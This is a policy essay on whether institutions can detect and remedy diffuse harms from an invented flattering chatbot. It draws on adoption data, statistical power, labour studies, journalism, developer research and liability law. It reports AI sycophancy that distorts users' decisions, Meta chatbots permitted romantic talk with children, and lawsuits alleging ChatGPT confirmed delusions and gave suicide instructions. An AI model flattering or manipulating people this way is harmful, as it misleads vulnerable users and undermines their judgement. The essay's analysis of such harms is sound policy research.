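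In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor say they never meant slow diffusion to settle questions of misuse. Their argument about jobs depends on how long organisations take to adopt AI. Attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt it, so the argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. They therefore rely on defences such as better software security and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

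They don't discuss what this reply implies for diffuse harms. People can use an agreeable chatbot on their phones without any organisation adopting it, so if slow organisational change doesn't protect against a lone hacker, it doesn't protect against the chatbot's faults either. The normal-technology view can still be right about these harms, but only if institutions notice and correct them quickly, because slow diffusion won't give them extra time.

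Narayanan and Kapoor say extraordinary interventions tend to act on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restrict people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of government. They warn that such measures have significant downsides and tend to expand. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it. It then had to relax the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

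A remedy for the agreeable chatbot needs none of these features. Researchers could first show that the flattery did harm, and a legislature could then pass an ordinary law that applied to the developer, which is directly responsible for the chatbot's tone. The objections to extraordinary intervention are therefore a weak reason to leave a diffuse harm alone once there is evidence of it, though they are stronger before then. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench a measure that doesn't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed.

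### What the figures for 2026 show

Narayanan and Kapoor asked people to watch the adoption rate, but there are several adoption rates, which differ mainly in whether they count consumers, firms or hours of work. They all measure how fast AI is spreading, not whether harm comes from use or whether institutions can act in time.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|---|
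| ChatGPT's weekly users | Over 800 million (October 2025) | 1.2 billion (September 2026) | Whether mass consumer use spreads slowly |
| US adults using generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) | Whether mass consumer use spreads slowly |
| US firms using AI, Census survey | 18% (end of 2025) | 22% (July 2026) | Whether organisations adopt slowly |
| US workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (mid-2024) | 39.2% (spring 2026) | Whether use at work spreads slowly |
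| US work hours with AI assistance | 4.1% (2024) | 6.3% (spring 2026) | Whether people rely on it heavily at work |
| US work hours saved | 1.6% (2024) | 2.2% (spring 2026) | Whether it has large economic effects |

The figures for adults come from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), and those for weekly use and hours come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Both draw on the same national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. People report their own use, so the numbers are approximate. To estimate the time saved, Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask workers how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI.

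Consumer use spread quickly at first and then slowed. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and 21 months later 45 per cent of American adults were using generative AI. Over the next 21 months the share rose by only 17 points. At that later pace, the logistic curve introduced earlier would take about 11 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that early enthusiasm is a bad guide to later growth. But significant American workplace rules typically take 4 to 11 years to write, longer than the 21 months generative AI took to reach nearly half of adults.

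Surveys may also miss some AI use. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* warns that people may not report AI built into other tools, such as spell-checkers and autocomplete. This is a serious gap for diffuse harms, because people can be affected by an AI system without knowing they use one.

Organisations have moved more slowly. If adoption continued at the pace shown in the Census figures, about half of American firms would be using AI by around 2031, and many of them would only just be starting to reorganise their work. Other surveys give much higher numbers. TechInformed reports a Federal Reserve note that cites both the Census Bureau's figure of 18 per cent of firms and an Atlanta Fed estimate that 78 per cent of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. The surveys use different questions, but differences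 in firm size alone could produce a large gap. If nine firms employ 10 people each, a tenth firm employs 910, and only the largest uses AI, then 10 per cent of firms have adopted it but 91 per cent of workers are at a firm that uses it.

People who use AI at work still use it for a limited part of their jobs. Dividing the 6.3 per cent of hours by the 39.2 per cent of workers who used it gives about 16 per cent of users' time, or six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. The share in 2024 was about 15 per cent, so most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users, and existing users increased their reliance only a little, if at all. However, the 4.1 per cent of hours assisted in 2024 is above the range of 0.5 to 3.5 per cent that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted for that year, so AI was probably used more than they thought.

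These figures can't yet show whether heavy use at work will take decades. The share of assisted hours will reach 50 per cent in 30 to 35 years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, but in seven or eight if it keeps growing by the same proportion. Technologies often grow by a steady proportion in their early years and then slow down, so the actual time may fall in between. Several more years of data would help to distinguish these paths, but on the faster one the share would by then be well on its way to 50 per cent.

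The survey of tasks gives the best evidence on safety-critical work. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are ones for which more than half of the workers who perform them use it. Only 16.8 per cent of medical secretaries use AI, well below the standard prediction of 61 per cent based on the content of their jobs. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, workers also use AI less than predicted to prescribe treatments and to check documents for compliance, where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter.

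In other jobs, AI use exceeded the predictions. About 71 per cent of special education teachers use AI, roughly double the predicted rate, and more people than expected use it to research laws and legal precedents. The researchers suggest that workers who are free to decide how they do their jobs find uses that nobody planned. A teacher who asks a chatbot how to handle a struggling pupil may get help that her school could not have provided. But if thousands of teachers get advice that is slightly wrong in the same way, their schools may have no record that would reveal the pattern.

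## What journalists and researchers can detect

Better records alone would not reveal slightly wrong advice, because a small rise in a common problem is hard to tell from chance. At the invented rate, about one user in 200 makes a bad decision each year because of the agreeable chatbot. If 10 per cent of people would make a serious mistake about their job, money or health in a year without the chatbot, the figure among its users would be about 10.5 per cent.

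### The statistics of small effects

The usual standard for a comparison of users and non-users accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and asks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that does exist. If the true rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

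where 7.85 follows from the choice of 5 and 80 per cent. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent takes under 700 people per group, which a university department could recruit. Detecting a rise from 10 to 10.5 per cent takes about 58,000. The difference is a tenth as large, and because the formula squares it, the study has to be about 85 times as big.

The numbers get much worse once most people use the product. If researchers give the chatbot to half their volunteers, many of the other half may use it anyway.

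| Share of the comparison group using the chatbot | Rate of serious mistakes in that group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 58,000 |
| 62% | 10.31% | 405,000 |
| 90% | 10.45% | 5.9 million |
| 100% | 10.5% | No number is enough |

The second row uses the share of American adults who had used generative AI by May 2026. Researchers could look for people who never use a chatbot, but a group that seems unexposed may still have been exposed, as Patterson found with lead.

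A bigger sample can't remove the other differences between users and non-users either. If users are a little younger, and younger people take more risks with their careers, age alone could produce a half-point difference. Researchers who studied ten million people would then measure that difference very precisely and still wrongly attribute it to AI use.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Economists who study young workers have samples of this size and still disagree about the cause of what they see. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million employees at a time. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help to do.

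Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89, whereas there would be 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. That is a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier.

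Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the change, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. A count of redundancies would not have shown it either, because firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and was largely absent where they use it to help them do the task. This difference is probably the paper's best evidence that AI is responsible.

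Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler suspect remote work instead. It makes new recruits harder to supervise and slows their learning, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced people. Their paper, *The Broken Ladder* (2026), examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom. The correlation between the rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical.

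Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each seem to explain the decline in the junior share of new hires. In occupations two standard deviations above average on either one, that share fell by about 5 percentage points by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler analyze both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply, often to a level they can't distinguish from zero. They argue that earlier studies could easily have mistaken one cause for the other, though they don't rule out strong effects of AI on jobs.

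Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran similar checks on the payroll data, comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

| Other factors taken into account | Gap for workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Education | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Remote work accounts for most of the apparent AI effect in one dataset and about a sixth of it in the other. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and classify jobs by seniority, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll data and classify workers by age. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring.

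Accounting for education reduces the gap more than accounting for remote work does, but the payroll data can't show why. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller gap is the right estimate. But language models are good at the sort of written-down knowledge that universities teach. If firms need fewer graduates for that reason, accounting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

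The timing doesn't settle it either. David Deming, a Harvard economist quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released, and thinks remote work is a more likely cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge an early decline but attribute much of it to the end of a pandemic boom in exposed occupations. By November 2022 those occupations had returned to their relative position of 2018 and 2019, and they have since fallen about 17 points below it. This further fall is good evidence against a simple return to normal, but weaker evidence against remote work, which has also continued.

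ADP's customers also differ from American employers overall, and few of them are very small firms. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, and disagree most on education, health and public administration.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to measure unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared each summer with earlier summers because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. According to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads*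 (2026), the rate was 7.3 per cent in summer 2026, compared with 6.3 per cent in 2022 and 7.8 per cent in 2024.

Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among young graduates relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one as unemployed raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no jump in 2026. They also found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

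This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the survey could miss a real increase of one percentage point. By the formula above, reliably detecting a rise from 6.3 to 7.3 per cent would take about 10,000 graduates in each summer, and a general household survey reaches few people in such a narrow group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same survey too noisy to follow young workers in particular occupations.

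Both findings could also be correct. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop is missing from the payroll of the bank that would have hired her, but a survey of unemployment can't detect her loss because she has a job. In the payroll data, total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in less exposed jobs nearly made up for the decline in exposed ones.

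Researchers don't even agree on who is losing out. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) finds that the decline in exposed occupations was among young workers without a degree, while the number of graduates in those occupations rose.

Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, economists have detected a change in where young people get hired but cannot say how much of it AI caused. They detected the change fairly quickly (the Stanford team first reported it in August 2025), but identifying the cause has been much slower, even though employment is one of the best-measured things in any economy. The agreeable chatbot's effects would be harder to trace because no one collects monthly data on bad decisions.

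The delay matters because the possible causes need different remedies. Lambert and Schindler think firms could fix a decline caused by remote work by managing junior staff better, whereas one caused by AI would need more dramatic policies. Knowing which firms adopted AI and when would help, but the firms are anonymous in ADP's records. A Danish study linked surveys of actual AI use to official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, though that may have been too early to look.

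Researchers can quickly trace an effect to AI when the effect is immediate and someone records every transaction. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of an online marketplace for freelancers, where writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release. Clients can stop hiring a freelance writer overnight, and the marketplace records every job and payment.

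### What reporters can find

Once journalists have a document or a witness, they can work much faster than researchers, because they don't need 58,000 people. On 14 August 2025 the news agency Reuters published an investigation into the internal rules for chatbots at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and to produce false medical information. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

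| Days after publication | Response |
|---|---|
| Before publication | Meta deletes the passages about romance with children after questions from Reuters |
| 1 | Senator Josh Hawley announces an investigation |
| 11 | 44 state attorneys general write to AI companies about the safety of children |
| 15 | Meta says it will train its chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers |
| 28 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies, including Meta, to provide information about their companion chatbots |

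Four weeks is very fast for an official response, though an order to provide information doesn't change a product. The delay came before the story, which appeared nearly two years after Meta launched its chatbots in September 2023. The investigation greatly shortened mobilisation, but it depended on somebody obtaining the document.

Reuters needed little work to trace the chatbot's behavior to Meta because Meta had written its policy down, and hardly anyone needed a study to be persuaded that a company shouldn't let software flirt with children. A developer whose chatbot is slightly too agreeable may have no such document to leak, because the fault could be an accident of training that nobody at the company has noticed. Reporters are also much better at finding policies and individual victims than at measuring how common a harm is. The Meta document did not show how many children had these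 conversations or what happened to them afterwards.

There are also fewer local journalists than there were. The *Local Journalist Index 2025*, from the media company Muck Rack and the campaign group Rebuild Local News, counts about 8 for every 100,000 Americans, compared with about 40 in 2002. National outlets can still investigate the big AI companies, as Reuters did. Local reporters are more likely to hear that several teachers in a district received the same odd advice, or that a benefits office has begun refusing unusual numbers of people, but many places no longer have any local reporters.

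Databases of AI incidents have the same limits. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit group, relies heavily on news reports. A harm reaches it only if the victim notices, suspects AI, and tells someone who publishes the story. Suppose that people suspect the chatbot in one in a thousand of the invented example's 1.5 million bad decisions a year, and that one in a thousand of those cases ends up in the news. The database would gain one or two entries a year.

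Each entry would also describe one person's bad luck. A fault can produce a single entry whether it affects one person or 300 million, so the number of entries is a weak measure of harm. The count may rise because AI is doing more damage or because editors have become more interested in it. These collections are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they are a poor basis for deciding that a diffuse harm is rare.

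### What developers can see

The best records of how chatbots treat people belong to the companies that run them. OpenAI used its own records to estimate how many users were in distress. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's records to study whether its chatbot, Claude, was distorting people's judgement. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used a tool designed to protect users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations and rate each for what they call disempowerment potential.

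In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might distort his beliefs by convincing him that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort his values by pressing him into ranking jobs above wildlife when he doesn't really think so. Or it might draft a public comment for him that doesn't express his view, so his action would conflict with his values even though he still sees the facts clearly.

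The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Even low rates add up across so many conversations, but these rates measure only potential harm. For privacy reasons, the researchers could examine only single conversations, so they usually could not learn what a user did next. The man who asks about leaving his job may never return to that conversation to say how it went. His conversation would probably not be rated severe anyway, because telling someone that his plan is brave is a mild fault. Most of the damage from an agreeable chatbot would come from such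 mild faults.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Their ratings therefore didn't help identify the problem, and a company that waited for complaints would be unlikely to find it.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Two new Claude models came out around then. The researchers can't say whether the models were responsible, because the mix of people sending feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. Even with the transcripts, a developer can't attribute a trend to its product without a comparison group.

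Outsiders can check less than that. They can criticise the definitions and test Claude's replies to scripted questions, but those tests don't show how often real users ask such things. Without access to the conversations, they can't draw a fresh sample and check the ratings against it. They also can't easily compare companies, because OpenAI counted users per week while Anthropic's researchers counted conversations, and neither figure can be converted into the other. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result, but outsiders can't tell what other developers have found and not published.

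### Reports, data access and staged release

Drug companies in the United States must report serious and unexpected reactions to regulators within 15 days of learning about them, so regulators don't have to wait for newspapers to find victims. Reporting can work very well when the injury is as distinctive as those from thalidomide. American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in August 1998. By the following July, doctors and others had reported 15 cases of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated infants, and health officials suspended its use. The manufacturer withdrew it in October, although the extra risk was only about one in 10,000.

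Most reactions are never reported to such a system. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported. The RotaShield cases still stood out because few infants have that kind of blockage. Compulsory reports from AI developers could similarly expose a cluster of psychotic episodes or suicides, and would be clearly better than press cuttings. They would do little to reveal ordinary bad decisions, because neither the user nor the developer would recognise these as something to report.

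Giving researchers access to the data would help with milder faults, since they could look for patterns that nobody had complained about. But the data a company shares can be incomplete. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered that one of the datasets Facebook had shared with academics left out about half of its American users. He caught the error because the figures didn't match a report that the company had published separately. Researchers who had only a single file from an AI developer couldn't make that comparison, so they need a way to draw their own samples. Because conversations with a chatbot are far more private than posts on Facebook, a sensible arrangement would let approved researchers work inside a secure system and take away only totals, as some national statistics offices already do.

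Even with access to past conversations, researchers still lack a comparison group, which a company can provide by releasing a product in stages. Facebook unintentionally provided one by opening at Harvard in 2004 and reaching other American colleges over the next two and a half years. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared surveys of students at colleges that had Facebook and colleges that did not yet have it. It found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health, by roughly a fifth as much as losing a job does. The comparison was possible only because the release was gradual, but nobody published it until 18 years after the launch.

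From 1986, health officials in the Gambia introduced a hepatitis B vaccine to one area after another over four years, partly because they couldn't reach every newborn at once. The vaccine was meant to prevent liver cancer, which can take decades to develop, so they chose the order at random to let researchers fairly compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people long after every area had the vaccine.

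An AI developer could do something similar without the delay of a trial before release. It could give a new version to nearly everyone and keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old one for a year. If the new version raised serious mistakes from 10 to 10.5 per cent, the developer would need about 58,000 people in each group to answer questions about how their decisions had turned out. If only one in 20 replied, it would have to ask about 1.2 million people in each group, or 0.4 per cent of the 300 million who seek advice. A test lasting a month would need roughly 700,000 replies per group, because fewer mistakes happen in a month and the difference is harder to see. (The people who reply may not be typical, and some won't know yet that they made a mistake.)

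Such a test measures only the difference between two versions. If both flatter people equally, the test will show no difference, just as Kehoe found nothing alarming when he compared workers who had all breathed lead. A developer that suspected flattery would have to test for it by giving one group a version trained to disagree more readily.

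## What liability law can reach

A lawsuit might oblige a developer to fix a chatbot's faults, while even a convincing study of them would not. A firm that has to pay for the injuries it causes can save money by preventing them. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Either way, nobody has to tell the firm which precautions to take, so it can look for the cheapest ones itself.

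Suppose that making the agreeable chatbot less flattering would cost its developer $200 million a year in lost subscriptions, and that each bad decision costs a user $1,000 on average. The 1.5 million bad decisions a year in the invented example would then cost users $1.5 billion. A developer liable for the full loss would make the chatbot less flattering if that prevented even a seventh of the damage.

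### When the threat of paying is too weak

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He based the choice between them on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Liability gives a firm too little reason to take care if the firm cannot pay in full, or if victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is dispersed, delayed or hard to trace.

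Large technology companies can pay for a good deal of harm. Meta made a profit of $60 billion in 2025, according to eMarketer's *Meta settlement raises the bar for teen mental health safeguards*. Inability to pay is a more serious problem when a small company builds a medical adviser on a free model. If the company has $2 million in assets and might do $50 million of damage, it can lose only the $2 million, so the other $48 million has no effect on its decisions.

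The greater problem with diffuse harms is that hardly anyone sues. Suppose that one in ten of the people who make a bad decision later realise it was bad, one in ten of those suspect the chatbot, and one in ten of those think a lawsuit is worth the trouble. Only 1,500 of the 1.5 million would sue. Even if they all won, the developer would pay $1.5 million a year, too little to make it give up $200 million in subscriptions. Delay reduces the number of lawsuits further, because claims have time limits and the developer may have retired the model by the time anyone complains.

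Courts could in theory make up for the missing claims by multiplying the damages. Here they would have to award each successful plaintiff $1 million for a $1,000 loss. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, so American courts could not award nearly that much.

Shavell's criterion of who knows more about the risk favours liability over regulation. The developer has the conversations and can test a change in the AI's tone, while a regulator would have to ask for the data. A liability system costs almost nothing to run until somebody sues, but a trial with expert witnesses is too expensive for a claim as small as $1,000.

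### Proving that the product caused the harm

A claimant who does sue usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. This is hard when the same injury also occurs in people who never used the product. Some American courts have therefore looked for statistics showing that exposure more than doubled the risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this test and ruled against two children born with limb defects, whose mothers had taken the morning-sickness drug Bendectin.

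The reasoning behind the test is simple arithmetic. Let *RR* be the relative risk, the rate of injury among people who used the product divided by the rate among similar people who did not. The share of injured users who would have escaped injury without the product is then

(*RR* − 1) / *RR*

and this exceeds one half only when *RR* is above 2.

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and 10,000 of them would have had a serious illness diagnosed late anyway. The chatbot is a little too reassuring, which raises the risk of a late diagnosis by 20 per cent, so 12,000 people are diagnosed late. Nobody can tell which 2,000 of them the chatbot harmed, and each of the 12,000 can show only a one in six chance that it harmed them. If statistics are their only evidence, all 12,000 lose their claims and the developer pays nothing.

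The test can also make a firm pay too much. If the chatbot raised the risk by 120 per cent, 22,000 people would get a late diagnosis, and each could show a 55 per cent chance that the chatbot caused the delay. All of them could win, including the 10,000 it had not harmed.

One alternative is to pay every claimant in proportion to the probability that the product caused their harm. If a late diagnosis costs $60,000 and that probability is one in six, each of the 12,000 claimants would receive $10,000. The developer would pay $120 million, which equals the harm it had done. Courts have mostly limited this approach to special cases, and it underpays the people the product injured while compensating many it did not.

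The doubling test has a weaker basis than the arithmetic suggests. A product may bring forward an injury that would have happened later, which harms the person without adding to the total. An average can also hide a group at much higher risk. In the example, a tenth of the users might be so anxious for reassurance that the chatbot tripled their risk, while everyone else's risk stayed the same. The total would still be 12,000 cases, but an anxious user could show a two in three chance that the chatbot was responsible.

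Chatbot users may be able to show that they belong to such a group, because there is a record of what they said and what the chatbot replied. A person who took a drug has no comparable record of how it affected her. If the woman who skipped her follow-up appointment had first written that she meant to go, then changed her mind after the chatbot praised her instincts, a jury could reasonably find causation without any statistics. The man who had half decided to leave his job would find causation harder to prove, because the transcript would show that he was already leaning that way. On the invented figures, his relative risk is 1.05, which gives a probability of causation of less than 5 per cent.

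### Combining claims

A class action lets one person sue on behalf of everybody with the same complaint, so a loss too small for one lawsuit can be worth pursuing for a million people. But American federal courts allow a class action for damages only if the questions the members share outweigh those that differ between them. The members of a class could share the question of whether a chatbot is too agreeable, but the court would have to examine each member's life to decide whether the chatbot made that person, for example, leave a job.

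Class actions work better when a company has treated everyone the same way. On 13 October 2026, for instance, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Subscribers might also argue that they paid for honest advice and received flattery. They would not need to prove that any decision went wrong. But they could probably recover only part of the subscription price, and free users would get nothing.

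Market-share liability deals with a different gap in the evidence, where claimants can't show which company's product harmed them. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California heard the case of a woman whose mother had taken DES, a hormone that doctors once prescribed to prevent miscarriage. DES caused cancer in some daughters of women who took it, but about 200 companies had made it and few families could say which company had made the mother's pills. The court let the woman sue the makers of a substantial share of the market, each of which would pay in proportion to its sales.

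Market-share liability helps a victim who knows what harmed her but not who made it. Someone who uses an agreeable chatbot knows which chatbot he used, but not whether it changed his decision. The doctrine also fits chatbots poorly because they differ from one another, whereas the DES companies sold the same drug. It would suit harms from AI-written text that people encounter across the internet, if they could first prove that such text had injured them.

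State governments can avoid more of these problems than private claimants can. A state attorney general suing for deception generally has to prove that a company misled consumers, but does not have to show which consumers were injured. In Smuha's terms, the state can sue on behalf of society as well as individuals.

### The lawsuits over chatbots

Most private suits against chatbot developers concern deaths or severe delusions. Claimants filed seven suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025, bringing the total of product liability suits against AI companies to 13, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025). The table shows how lawsuits over four deaths have progressed.

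| Case | Death | Suit filed | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | February 2024 | October 2024 | Agreement to settle, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | April 2025 | August 2025 | OpenAI denies causation, November 2025 |
| Estate of Soelberg v. OpenAI | August 2025 | December 2025 | Judge lets the suit continue, April 2026 |
| Habib v. OpenAI | April 2026 | October 2026 | Suit filed |

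The families went to court within four to eight months, which is very fast compared with past corrections. They knew when the harm had occurred, and they could read the conversations.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, though Tech Justice Law, an organisation that brings such cases, still listed this one as active in February. A settlement leaves open how a court would classify flattery, which is both a design choice and something the chatbot expresses.

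Adam Raine, who was 16, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later asked it about methods of suicide. His parents say that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that, according to OpenAI, he had misused the product in breach of its terms, had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, and had sought help from people who ignored him. The dispute shows the problem of background risk in a single case, since OpenAI attributes the death to other causes while his parents blame the conversations.

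Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. According to his estate, ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His mother's estate and his own sued separately, in state and federal court. The April 2026 ruling decided only that both suits could go ahead together, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Neither this ruling nor the one in Garcia decided whether a chatbot had caused a death.

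In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The suits most relevant to diffuse harm came on 14 October 2026, when eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe and reliable (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Most of their examples involve physical danger, but they also mention poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. A court could therefore consider the chatbot's ordinary tone even if no individual user sues.

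### How long the social media cases took

Social media is the closest digital comparison for which the lag has been measured. Meta's Instagram is a convenient starting point for that measurement because it appears in most of the big cases.

| Date | Event | Years since Instagram's launch |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Instagram launches | 0 |
| September 2021 | Newspapers publish leaked Meta research on teenagers | 11 |
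| October 2023 | Dozens of states sue Meta | 13 |
| March 2026 | Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles find against Meta | 15 |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with nearly every state | 16 |

Instagram passed 100 million users in early 2013. A broad remedy came more than 13 years later, in a settlement that still needed court approval when the California Attorney General announced it. The states' suit took 34 months, so most of that time passed before they filed it.

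The New Mexico jury ruled on 24 March 2026 and the Los Angeles jury a day later, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The New Mexico penalty was $375 million. In Los Angeles a young woman won $6 million from Meta and YouTube, and Fortune (2026) puts Meta's share at $4.2 million. Under California law, the Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether the defendants' conduct was a "substantial factor" in her injury, and they heard about her life in detail. They did not have to decide how social media affects teenagers in general, which researchers still dispute. A court can therefore act before scientists agree, though it can also be wrong about one person in a way that a large study would not be.

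The judge refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, and the companies appealed in July. A second trial there was due to test the claims of two teenagers, now 16 and 18. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that they say they began using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at about 9. About seven to nine years therefore passed between their first use of the other platforms and the trial. The trial ended without a verdict. TikTok and YouTube had settled earlier, Meta settled as the trial began, and Snap settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

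Morris writes in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that about 9,800 injury cases against the four companies are still pending, roughly 2,000 of them from school districts. The first federal case from a school district also settled, in May 2026, and the next trial is due in January 2027. Courts could not try thousands of cases at this speed, so they use a few as tests to help both sides estimate what the others are worth.

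The 7,800 or so individual suits also give a rough idea of how few victims sue. The United States has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17. If social media had seriously harmed 1 per cent of them (an invented figure), or 210,000 teenagers, fewer than 4 per cent of those harmed would have gone to court.

The settlement with the states reaches many more people. Meta will pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion, and Texas separately received more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). About $5 billion depends on whether Meta's rivals accept similar terms. That condition gives the states a reason to pursue the rivals too, which is a practical answer to the excuse that users would only move to a competitor.

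### What the new European rules cover

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, however the customer receives it, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

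The directive also makes those things easier to prove. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective or caused the damage if the company refuses. Courts can also presume either when a case is too technical for the claimant to prove, if she first shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. A claimant with a one in six chance would struggle to meet that condition.

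The directive covers death, physical injury, damage to private property, loss of personal data and, explicitly for the first time, medically recognised psychological harm. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a customer whose AI agent makes a foolish purchase can't use the directive to recover the money. It also doesn't cover discrimination or loss of privacy on their own.

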